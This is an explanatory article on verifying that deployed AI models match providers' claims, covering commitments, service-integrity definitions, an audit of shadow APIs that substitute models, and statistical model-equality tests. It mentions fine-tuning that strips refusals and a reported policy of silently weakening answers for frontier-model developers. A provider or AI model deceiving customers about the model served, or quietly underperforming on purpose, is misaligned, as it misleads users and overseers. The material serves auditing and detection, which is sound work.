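# Model assurance: verifying that deployed AI models behave as claimed

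## What model assurance means and what it must show

Model assurance means giving people outside an AI provider good reason to believe that the deployed model is the one the provider describes, and that it behaves as described. The provider is whoever runs the model and makes claims about it, and an auditor is anyone else who examines those claims. The field draws on statistics, cryptography, hardware design, auditing and product certification, because none of them alone connects a test result to a decision the model later makes about a person.

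Suppose an insurer uses a private model to approve or deny household claims. The regulator has a test report showing that the model decided 94% of 1,000 past claims correctly. Some months later, a customer receives a letter denying a claim for a burst pipe. The customer did not see the test, cannot inspect the model because it is a trade secret, and cannot tell whether the model that denied the claim is the one that was tested. The report is relevant to this denial only if many things are true that neither the report nor the letter states.

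A firm that buys access to a hosted language model under a version name is in much the same position. It pays for the named version, sends text and gets text back. It chose the model based on benchmark scores, but those scores were measured on the model the provider tested, which may not be the one the firm is using.

### Assurance and the words around it

The standard definition of assurance comes from engineering and is older than the current interest in AI. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) quotes the same words to introduce the method of DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies ships and certifies industrial systems. A note to the definition adds that assurance is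 always about a claim, so under this definition a model cannot be assured in general.

Under the standard, a claim must be a true-or-false statement that puts limits on an unambiguously defined property, for a stated period and under stated conditions, and that also limits the uncertainty. A claim about an AI model must also name the model. "Our claims model is accurate" does not qualify. "Version 3 of the claims model decides at least 94% of household claims filed in 2026 as a panel of senior adjusters would" comes close, but the test score of 940 out of 1,000 does not quite support it. The 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could well be 93%. "At least 92%" would be a safer claim on the same evidence.

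A customer whose claim is denied cares how often denials are wrong, which overall accuracy does not measure. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test claims deserved payment, and that the model approved 880 of those and denied 60 of the other 100. It made 940 correct decisions, so it is 94% accurate, but 20 of its 80 denials, or one in four, were wrong. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only the accuracy omits the error rate among denials, which is the figure the customer needs.

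Several related terms describe activities that can give grounds for confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. Running the insurer's model on 1,000 old claims and counting the errors is an evaluation, even if nobody has made a statement about the model to check. The paper defines "verification" as confirming whether a specific statement is true. For example, an auditor might compare the model file on the insurer's server with the one that was tested, or confirm that the model does not take the customer's postcode as an input.

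The 15026 standard distinguishes confidence that a system, as specified, meets real-world needs from confidence that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification. Engineers usually call the first validation and the second verification. If the insurer's specification is "decide as past adjusters did", validation means checking whether past adjusters are a good example to follow, perhaps by comparing their decisions with the outcomes of appeals. Usage varies, though. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on machine learning in safety-critical systems, classes both testing and static analysis (examining the algorithm without running it) as verification, provided that the aim is to show that the model meets defined safety requirements.

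An audit is larger than an evaluation or a verification, and normally includes both. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. At the insurer, auditors would read the test logs, ask staff how they chose the 1,000 claims, find out who has the authority to replace the model, and rerun part of the test.

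Certification ends in a formal statement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the general vocabulary for testing and certifying products, distinguishes certification from validation and verification. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the standard's definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment". A certification body might issue the insurer a certificate that its procedures for managing the model meet a published standard, for one line of business and for a set period. "Attestation" here means issuing a statement that conformity has been demonstrated. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Hardware engineers use the same word for a processor's signed statement about the code and data loaded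 into a protected environment.

"Model assurance" is not a settled term. Laplante and Kuhn (2022) use the term "AI assurance" in *AI Assurance for the Public* and include checks that continue after delivery. DNV prefers "assurance of AI-enabled systems", which covers the sensors, operators and surroundings as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" and want auditors to examine the whole company. Banks have done related work for years under the name "model validation". The governing American text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026 to replace a 2011 letter.

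These fields can share methods more easily than conclusions. A bank validates a model mainly to protect itself from bad decisions, and its own staff may do the validating, whereas the insurer's customer needs confidence that does not rest on the insurer's word. The Federal Reserve guidance also leaves out generative AI, so it does not cover the hosted language model. The 15026 vocabulary excludes services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, so it covers neither the insurer's model nor the hosted model.

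### The argument in five premises

DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance current as a system changes, compares the work to presenting a case in court. There is a claim, there is evidence, and there is an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The 15026 standard adds the logician's distinction between a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and a sound one, whose premises are in fact true. Test reports tend to supply the evidence and leave the argument to the reader. Written out for the insurer, it runs from the report to the customer's letter through five premises:

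1. The deployed model is the examined model.
2. The examiner carried out the examination as reported.
3. The examination measured the property that the provider claims.
4. The result holds on the inputs that the model meets in use, and over time.
5. The examiner is competent, had enough access and is independent of the provider.

Any of them can fail while the other four hold.

Suppose the examiner tested a large model and the insurer later replaced it with a smaller one to save money. The 94% would still be true of the large model, but that model would no longer be making the decisions. This is called model substitution, which means serving a model other than the claimed one for some or all requests. The incentive is even clearer for hosted language models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider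 that keeps claiming to serve the requested model while a cheaper one produces the responses. The paper notes that this is hard to detect from final answers alone, because related models respond alike to many prompts.

Alternatively, the model is the right one, but the test did not go as described. The insurer's staff began with 1,060 claims and dropped 60 as "incomplete files" after seeing that the model had got them all wrong. With those claims included, the accuracy is 940 out of 1,060, or just under 89%. A reader could not tell this from the report. Brundage and colleagues complain more generally that public information about AI systems rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether negative findings were softened or withheld.

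The third premise can fail through a more innocent mistake. The test needs a right answer for each claim, and the easiest source is the record of what human adjusters decided. If they spent years denying burst-pipe claims that the policy covered, a model trained on their decisions would learn to deny them too, and the test would count each repeated error as a success. The insurer would be reporting agreement with its past decisions as correctness. The Federal Reserve guidance for banks recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. That is harder for claims decisions, because a wrongly denied customer who does not appeal leaves no corrected record.

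A good measurement can also go out of date, or may never have applied to the conditions in which the model is used. The 1,000 test claims may come from mild winters, while the customer's pipe burst in the hardest freeze in a decade, when thousands of unusual claims arrived in a week. DNV gives the example of a ship whose vision model worked in testing, but which then encounters fog, glare or an unfamiliar port. The software changes too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. How far a passed test predicts behaviour in use is probably the hardest of the five questions, and checking the other premises carefully does not answer it.

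The last premise would fail if the report were signed by a consultancy whose largest client is the insurer, and which received only a spreadsheet of results, never touched the model, and employed nobody who could have judged the test. Even if everything in the report were true, the customer would have no reason to think so. The report would lack what the Federal Reserve guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to make it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Outside examiners often lack that standing even when they have the expertise and independence.

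This case shows that if the first four premises are true, the deployed model has the claimed property, whoever examined it. The fifth premise is needed because the customer cannot check those four in person and has to rely on someone who did. Strong technical evidence can reduce that reliance. If a customer can check a mathematical proof that a certain model produced a certain decision, the examiner's honesty hardly matters on that point.

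A false premise removes the justification for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The smaller model that the insurer secretly substituted might happen to be better than the one in the report. There is still no assurance, because assurance by definition requires justification.

Confidence also falls quickly when an argument depends on five premises at once. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure of each premise. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If the regulator doesn't know how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Either way, it cannot exceed the figure for the weakest premise, so near-perfect proof of the model's identity helps little if the test measured the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues respond to this by grading audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on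 trust. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

Even when every premise holds, the report gives the customer reason to believe only that the model gets a certain share of such cases right. An appeal would have to settle whether the burst-pipe decision is one of them. *When AI Joins the Party*, from ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, includes an anecdote, with no company named, about a customer who asked why a system had declined a claim and an agent who could offer only a confidence score.

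### Four kinds of claim

Providers make claims of quite different sorts, and evidence for one sort can be worthless for another.

| What the claim is about | The insurer | The hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model runs | The model deciding claims today is the one the examiner tested in March | Requests for the named version go to that version |
| How an output was computed | This denial came from running that model on this customer's file | This answer came from the named model at the requested settings |
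| What property the model has | It decides at least 92% of household claims correctly | It solves a stated share of a set of programming problems |
| How the provider built or safeguards it | No medical records went into training, and an employee reviews every large denial | No customer's text went into training, and a filter screens dangerous requests |

*Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, a newsletter by projectvail, distinguishes verifiability from accuracy and treats both as prerequisites for any deeper study of a model's behaviour. Verifiability is the ability to prove that an output came from the model it supposedly came from. The newsletter's examples are loan approvals and the deployment of military resources, where decisions should come from the same models that were rigorously tested for the purpose. The distinction matters because the two properties are easy to confuse. A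 zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data, can establish that an insurer's model produced a denial, but not that the denial was correct.

A claim about accuracy, in turn, describes a particular model, so it is useless to the customer until someone establishes which model is running. Claims about how the provider built or safeguards a model differ because they concern past events and the conduct of staff. Inspecting the finished model seldom reveals what went into its training, and it never shows whether an employee really reads the large denials. To check these claims, an auditor mostly needs records and some reason to trust them.

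### Weights, hashes and commitments

A trained model is in practice a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights. Running the trained model is called inference. Given an input x and weights w, the program computes an output f(x, w). For the insurer, x is the claim file and the output might be a score between 0 and 1, with any claim that scores above 0.5 denied. That cut-off is not in the weights. If the insurer lowers it to 0.4, it will deny some customers it would have paid, even though the model file is the same.

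Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means the same model can give different answers to the same question. At a temperature near zero, the top-scoring token is drawn almost every time. Customers usually reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive outputs but doesn't let them see the system that produces those outputs.

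Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. In the simplest scheme, the provider picks a step size and rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.4137 is stored as 41 steps, and the model computes with 0.41. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation usually changes the outputs only a little, but sometimes enough to change a close decision. Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so they treat a 16-bit model and its 8-bit or 4-bit version as the same model, though a customer who paid for the 16-bit model may disagree.

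A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value, 256 bits for SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. Changing one weight in seven billion produces a completely different hash, so a hash is a convenient way to link a claim to a specific model. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim that contains the property, a description, the metric, the value, the context and the evidence, including the model's hash. One sample record gives an image classifier a robustness score of 0.85 under a named attack on a named dataset. The hash identifies the file the record is about, but it does not show that anyone ran the test properly or that the same file is in service anywhere.

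A digital signature ties a statement to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a document, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. If the examiner signs the insurer's test report, the customer can confirm that it came from the examiner and that no one has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

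The insurer also wants to fix its model publicly while keeping it secret, which it can do with a commitment. It picks a long random number r, computes c = H(w, r), where H is a hash function and w is the model's weights, and publishes only c. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing useful about the weights, and binding, meaning that the insurer cannot later produce different weights that match the same c. Hiding requires the random number because, without it, anyone who suspected that the insurer was using a freely downloadable model could hash that model and compare the result with c.

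The insurer could publish the commitment c before the examination begins. The examiner receives w and r in confidence, recomputes c to check that it matches, runs the test on those weights, and signs a report that quotes c. The insurer then cannot claim that the examiner saw a different model. The customer with the burst pipe knows that the file committed to by c scored 94%, without having seen the weights. But the customer still doesn't know whether that file was used for the letter, because the commitment doesn't constrain what the insurer's servers run.

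## When the deployed model counts as the claimed model

A commitment fixes the file of model weights, but the answers customers receive also depend on the rest of the service. The provider chooses the numerical format, the sampling settings and the reasoning mode, which controls how much working the model writes out before it answers. It may add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the customer's text. It also runs safety filters, tools such as web search, and routing software that decides which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Anyone checking whether the deployed model is the examined one must first decide which of these parts may change.

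### What a model name fixes

The name of a model that anyone can download usually refers to a particular file, so it specifies the weights and their numerical format. Whoever runs the model can ignore any sampling settings the developer recommends. The name of a hosted model specifies only what the provider commits to keeping fixed. A name that contains a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, suggests that the weights will stay the same, while a name like deepseek-chat does not.

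How the customer reaches the model also matters. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, point out that API customers set the sampling parameters and the prompt. With a coding agent, which reads, edits and runs code for a developer, the provider controls both and may legitimately change them while serving the same model.

Some model names refer to safeguards as well as weights. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them. A Fable 5 customer who received Mythos 5 by mistake would have the right weights but would be missing some of the safeguards that are part of the product.

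### Three standards of sameness

"The same model" can mean any of three things. *Identical weights* means that the file on the server has the same hash as the claimed model's file. *Identical output distribution* means that, for every input, the service produces each possible output with the same probability as the claimed model. *Equal performance* means that both models get the same score on a stated task, within a stated margin.

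If two models have the same output distribution, they perform equally well on any task that depends only on outputs, but equal performance doesn't guarantee the same output distribution. Suppose the insurer's old and new models each decide 940 of the same 1,000 claims correctly. If their errors fall on different claims, the models disagree on 120 claims. Identical weights guarantee neither the same output distribution nor equal performance, because settings outside the weights file, such as the insurer's cut-off, also affect decisions.

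| Change to the service | Weights | Output distribution | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official low-precision version | Different | Slightly different | Usually about equal |
| Added system prompt | Same | Different | Depends on the prompt |
| Light fine-tune that removes refusals | Different | Very different on dangerous requests | About equal on ordinary tasks |
| Router sending one request in five elsewhere | Same for four requests in five | Different | Depends on the other model |
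| Silent update under the same name | Different | Different | Often equal or better |
| Unintended serving bug | Usually the same | Different while it lasts | Worse, sometimes too slightly to notice |

Low-precision versions are hard to classify because the developer often publishes them itself. Lu and colleagues accept the official 8-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, as a legitimate way to serve it, but count the official 4-bit release as a substitute. Both would count as the claimed model under the definition in the paper on hosted models, which identifies a model by family and size. Measuring the two files would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the customer bought.

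A system prompt can make a service worse without changing the model's weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent on 16 April 2026 that told the model to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. In March, Anthropic had also lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, a change it announced in the product and reversed a month later. Neither change affected customers who used the same models through the API.

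Light fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its other behaviour nearly intact. A firm that compares scores on programming problems might find no difference between the original and altered models, but a regulator worried about dangerous requests would consider them different. How well equal performance works as a standard therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and people tend to choose tasks on which they expect the model to be useful.

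*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes the output distribution of a partly diverted service as a mixture, (1 − r)P + rR, where P is the claimed model's distribution, R is the other model's and r (ε in the paper) is the share of requests diverted. Suppose the insurer's router sends one claim in five to a cheaper model that decides 84% of claims correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 84% = 92%, so a stated accuracy of "at least 92%" would still be true. But one customer in five now faces an error rate of 16% instead of 6%.

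A router can be part of the claimed service if the provider discloses it, but an undisclosed router that diverts the same share of requests is partial model substitution. Some disclosed routers have a safety purpose. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would pass queries on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI wrote that page, a test version of its command-line tool notified users of rerouting, and its other clients were due to do so within days. According to the news site Silicon Canals, Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker answers, without notice, to people developing frontier language models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A later Anthropic help page lists such work among the requests that the company blocks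 and may pass to another model.

After a silent update, the test results still describe the old model, even if the new one is better.

### When nobody intended the change

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a service accidentally came to differ from its description. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server once was likely to be sent there again.

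Two more faults appeared in late August. One was a misconfigured server setting that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other was in the compiler, the software that translates the model's program for a particular chip. To save time, the service used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. Under certain conditions, the compiler fault made this method drop the most probable token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

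A hash of the weights would probably have matched throughout, since the faults were in routing, a server setting and a compiler. Anthropic applies an equal-performance standard, aiming for the same quality on each of the three kinds of chip that serve Claude, but its performance tests missed the problem. The company says this was because its evaluations were noisy, the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong.

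Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, though customers have no evidence for this beyond the company's statement. Intent affects whether a provider deserves blame, but a customer who wants to rely on a test result needs to know whether the service still behaves like the model that was tested. An honest mistake can change that behavior as much as fraud can.

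### Service integrity and the choice of epsilon

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on hosted language models, turn the second standard into a definition with some slack in it. They call the property service integrity and say that earlier classifications of security goals lack it. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for, S the function that actually serves requests, and X the workload, meaning the set of inputs that the promise covers. Service integrity requires two things for every input x in X:

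- D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε
- c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M\*(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, including any hidden reasoning, at the published settings. D is a distance measure that the two parties agree on, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance they will tolerate. In the second condition, which covers billing, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price and c is the amount charged. At $10 per million tokens, a request that uses 3,000 tokens must cost 3 cents.

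Charging for 4,000 tokens would break the second condition. A provider could instead break the first by making the model reason twice as long as it needs to and billing honestly for 6,000 tokens, because the hidden reasoning is part of the output. Zhou and colleagues report that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, and that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect either violation. Routers also complicate the price. Under Anthropic's rules for Opus 5, the charge for a request that falls back to another model depends on when the block happened and which filter caused it.

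Zhou and colleagues include ε to allow for harmless numerical differences, which arise when a provider changes chips or processes requests in different batches. Setting ε to zero would put nearly every provider in breach. Zhang and colleagues' gateway audit compared providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to quantisation and differences in low-level code.

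A larger ε allows larger deviations from the claimed model. Suppose D is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. With ε = 0.05, the probability of any type of answer can differ by at most five percentage points on any input. A router that diverts a random fifth of requests to another model shifts the output distribution by one fifth of the distance between the two models, so by at most 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the provider could therefore divert a random fifth of requests to any model, however bad, and still comply.

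Choosing ε is harder for long outputs. If a new chip shifts the distribution of each next token by 0.001, the distance between the distributions of complete 1,000-token answers can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. An ε large enough to allow this difference would also allow many others.

The parties could instead choose a more forgiving D. If the insurer's model gives a claim a score of 0.4138 where it used to give 0.4137, total variation treats the two outputs as completely different, even though the decision is the same. Comparing decisions avoids this false alarm, but it also misses any drift in the scores until it changes a decision. D and ε define which changes the customer has agreed to accept, so the contract should specify them rather than leave an auditor to choose them afterwards.

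There may be no good value of ε if the comparison uses a single reference configuration. Lu and colleagues measured how far a coding agent running Qwen3.5-27B moved from its default behaviour. On their standardised scale, three permitted configuration changes moved it by 4.6 to 13.5, while three altered versions of the weights, including the 4-bit release and one with refusals removed, moved it by 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration also accepted all three altered versions. These figures come from one model doing one kind of work, but the cause looks general. A new prompt or reasoning mode affects everything an agent does, while a small edit to the weights may barely change its behaviour on ordinary tasks.

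### An audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, provides the best-documented case of services that may not supply the models they name. It examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known proprietary models without documenting how they obtain it, including in countries where the developers do not offer access. The audit excluded documented resellers and routing platforms that disclose where requests go.

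To find shadow APIs, the researchers started with papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects called a language model through an API, including 21 that used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, and repeated the search with any new addresses they found until no more appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the audit was published.

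The audit tested three popular services between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 endpoints (one per model per service). The researchers sent each endpoint crafted questions and used a fingerprinting tool to find the closest match among known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official service did. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

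Some of the mismatches look like plain substitution. One service charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. More oddly, an endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini-2.0-flash matched the newer Gemini-2.5-flash.

On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three shadow APIs averaged about 37%. Yet all three endpoints fingerprinted as Gemini-2.5-flash, although one of them was among the three that deviated. The researchers guess that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. If so, customers got the right weights but much less accurate answers to medical questions.

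In the opposite case, two services sold what they called GPT-5, but fingerprinting identified it as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a mathematics competition, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. It is hard to believe that a model with nine billion parameters did that well, since Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.33% of the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves. The paper suggests that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks. It seems at least as likely that the fingerprinting tool misidentified the model, perhaps because the real one was missing from its list.

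Zhang and colleagues at CISPA write that a fingerprint match supports the identification of a model but does not prove it. They use "deceptive model claim" to describe a mismatch between the advertisement and the evidence, which does not establish what the operator intended. They do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. A service that passes the test could still be running a good enough imitation, and it can change its supplier the next day.

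### Putting the configurations into the claim

Lu and colleagues propose that a claim should specify a model and a finite list of authorised configurations. The provider is honest if it serves that model in one of the listed configurations throughout the audit. In the notation above, some configuration g on the list must satisfy D(S(x), M_g(x)) ≤ ε for every input x, where M_g is the claimed model in configuration g. Without such a list, a tester has to guess what counts as honest service and may wrongly flag an honest provider. All six existing tests that Lu and colleagues tried made this error in at least one authorised configuration.

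The insurer's list can be short. The insurer might claim that every household decision in 2026 comes from the weights behind commitment c, at 16-bit precision, with a cut-off of 0.5 and no other model involved. The provider of a hosted language model would have to list more, including the permitted precisions, the default reasoning effort, any system prompt it adds, the topics that trigger rerouting and the model that answers instead. It should also state how much notice customers get before a change, and what share of requests may go wrong through faults before the provider is in breach.

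A provider will want a long list of authorised configurations because each one gives it more freedom, but each one also makes the model's name less informative. If a claim for Gemini-2.5-flash allowed reasoning to be switched off, an endpoint that scored 37% on MedQA could count as serving the claimed model. This assumes the CISPA researchers are right in their guess that switching off reasoning caused the low score. The official service scored 83.82% with a different configuration, so a provider that quotes a benchmark score has to say which configuration produced it.

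## Checking a model's identity from its answers

A firm that buys access to a hosted language model can do little on its own beyond sending prompts and reading the answers. It cannot hash the weights or inspect the router. Stronger evidence usually needs the provider's help. Zhang and colleagues, for example, have the provider run a small add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour words from a secret list, which an auditor with the key can then look for. Other researchers have studied how well a customer can check a model's identity using only prompts and answers.

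The customer with the burst pipe can't check the model's identity, because one letter is a single sample and no claimant can submit a thousand test claims. The insurer's regulator could check it if it kept a copy of the examined model. That model always gives the same claim the same score, so the regulator could submit old claims to the live service and compare the scores directly with the copy's. This comparison is much harder for a language model, because its answers vary from one request to the next.

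### Simple checks

The obvious first step is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked four open models and their 8-bit versions to identify themselves 500 times each. The models gave at most their family and developer. When asked directly about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually changed even the family name it gave.

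Benchmark scores don't reliably identify a model either. In the same study, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version did slightly better than the original. Scores are even harder to interpret when the provider keeps its temperature setting secret, because a low score could come from either a high temperature or a weaker model.

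A customer with its own copy of an open model could try a stricter test. It would set the temperature to zero to remove randomness from sampling, run the same prompt locally and through the API, and compare the two texts word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with two models and 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute the mismatches to differences in the providers' software and to arithmetic on graphics chips, which is not perfectly repeatable. One changed token early in an answer can change everything after it. The customer therefore has to compare distributions of answers statistically.

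### False accusations and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only when the data would be surprising if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the API's answers have the same distribution as the claimed model's. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The customer rejects the hypothesis, and in effect accuses the provider, when the p-value is at most a threshold α, often 0.05.

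The false-accusation rate of such a test is the chance that it rejects a service that is honest, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below α. Its power is the chance that it rejects a service that is not honest. A test with a power of 0.05 at α = 0.05 is worthless, since the customer could do equally well by accusing one service in twenty at random.

Repeating a test raises the risk of a false accusation. If a customer tests an honest service at the 5% significance level every day for 30 days, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. A high p-value doesn't prove that the right model is running, because a test with low power also returns high p-values for substitute models.

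### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a test that needs only text. It has five steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts and a maximum answer length. The verdict applies only to these prompts.
2. Collect N answers from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model, and N from the API at the same sampling settings.
3. Choose a kernel, a function k that measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are.
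4. Estimate the distance between the two distributions from the average similarities.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times to find out how often chance alone produces so large a distance.

The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the API's. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average, y and y′ are independent answers from the reference, and z and z′ are independent answers from the API. If both sources have the same distribution, two answers from different sources are on average as alike as two from one source, and the terms cancel to zero.

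Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token, after padding the shorter answer. They call it the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ. It is quick to compute but misses some differences between models. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", each word is equally common at each position in both, so the MMD is zero. A kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others would detect any difference given enough answers. But when answers are 50 tokens long, two samples rarely contain an identical pair, so a small test would provide almost no information.

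As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the prompt is "Why did the pipe burst?" and every answer has three words. The reference gives "water froze inside", "water froze overnight" and "ice formed inside". The API gives "water pipes corrode", "old pipes corrode" and "old pipes froze".

The three pairs of reference answers match at 2, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The three pairs of API answers match at 2, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.67. Of the nine pairs made of one reference answer and one API answer, two match at one position (the word "water") and seven at none, an average of 0.22. The estimate of MMD² is 1 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.22 = 2.22.

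To get the p-value, the customer pools all six answers and divides them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways. The real division gives 2.22 and the next largest value is 1.11, so one division in ten gives a value as large as the real one, and p = 0.1. That is too high to reject at the 5% level, and no three answers per side could give a lower p-value. Four answers per side allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.029. Larger samples have too many divisions to try them all, so software uses a random selection.

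### Results from simulations and from summer 2024

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five open models at full precision with altered versions, some quantised and some watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They cut the answers off at 50 tokens and collected about 10 per prompt, or 250 from each version. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%.

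The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, but this probably matters little because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision. The test also detected light fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the altered model's continuations of Wikipedia text had shifted enough for the test to catch the change more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies' services now. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper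 discloses this and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test means that the distribution of answers differs, but something other than a different model could be the cause. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights, measured by MMD, as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But when the researchers asked it to continue a reference to a book, its three sample answers in the paper all gave the same publisher and year, while the reference model's answers varied. The right weights at a lower temperature could produce that pattern. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 from every provider, but a customer cannot confirm that a provider applied it.

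### Why partial substitution is hard to see

A provider can save money by diverting only some requests to another model. The customer then samples from the mixture introduced earlier, Q = (1 − r)P + rR, where r is the share of answers from that model. A second way of writing the MMD shows how this affects the test.

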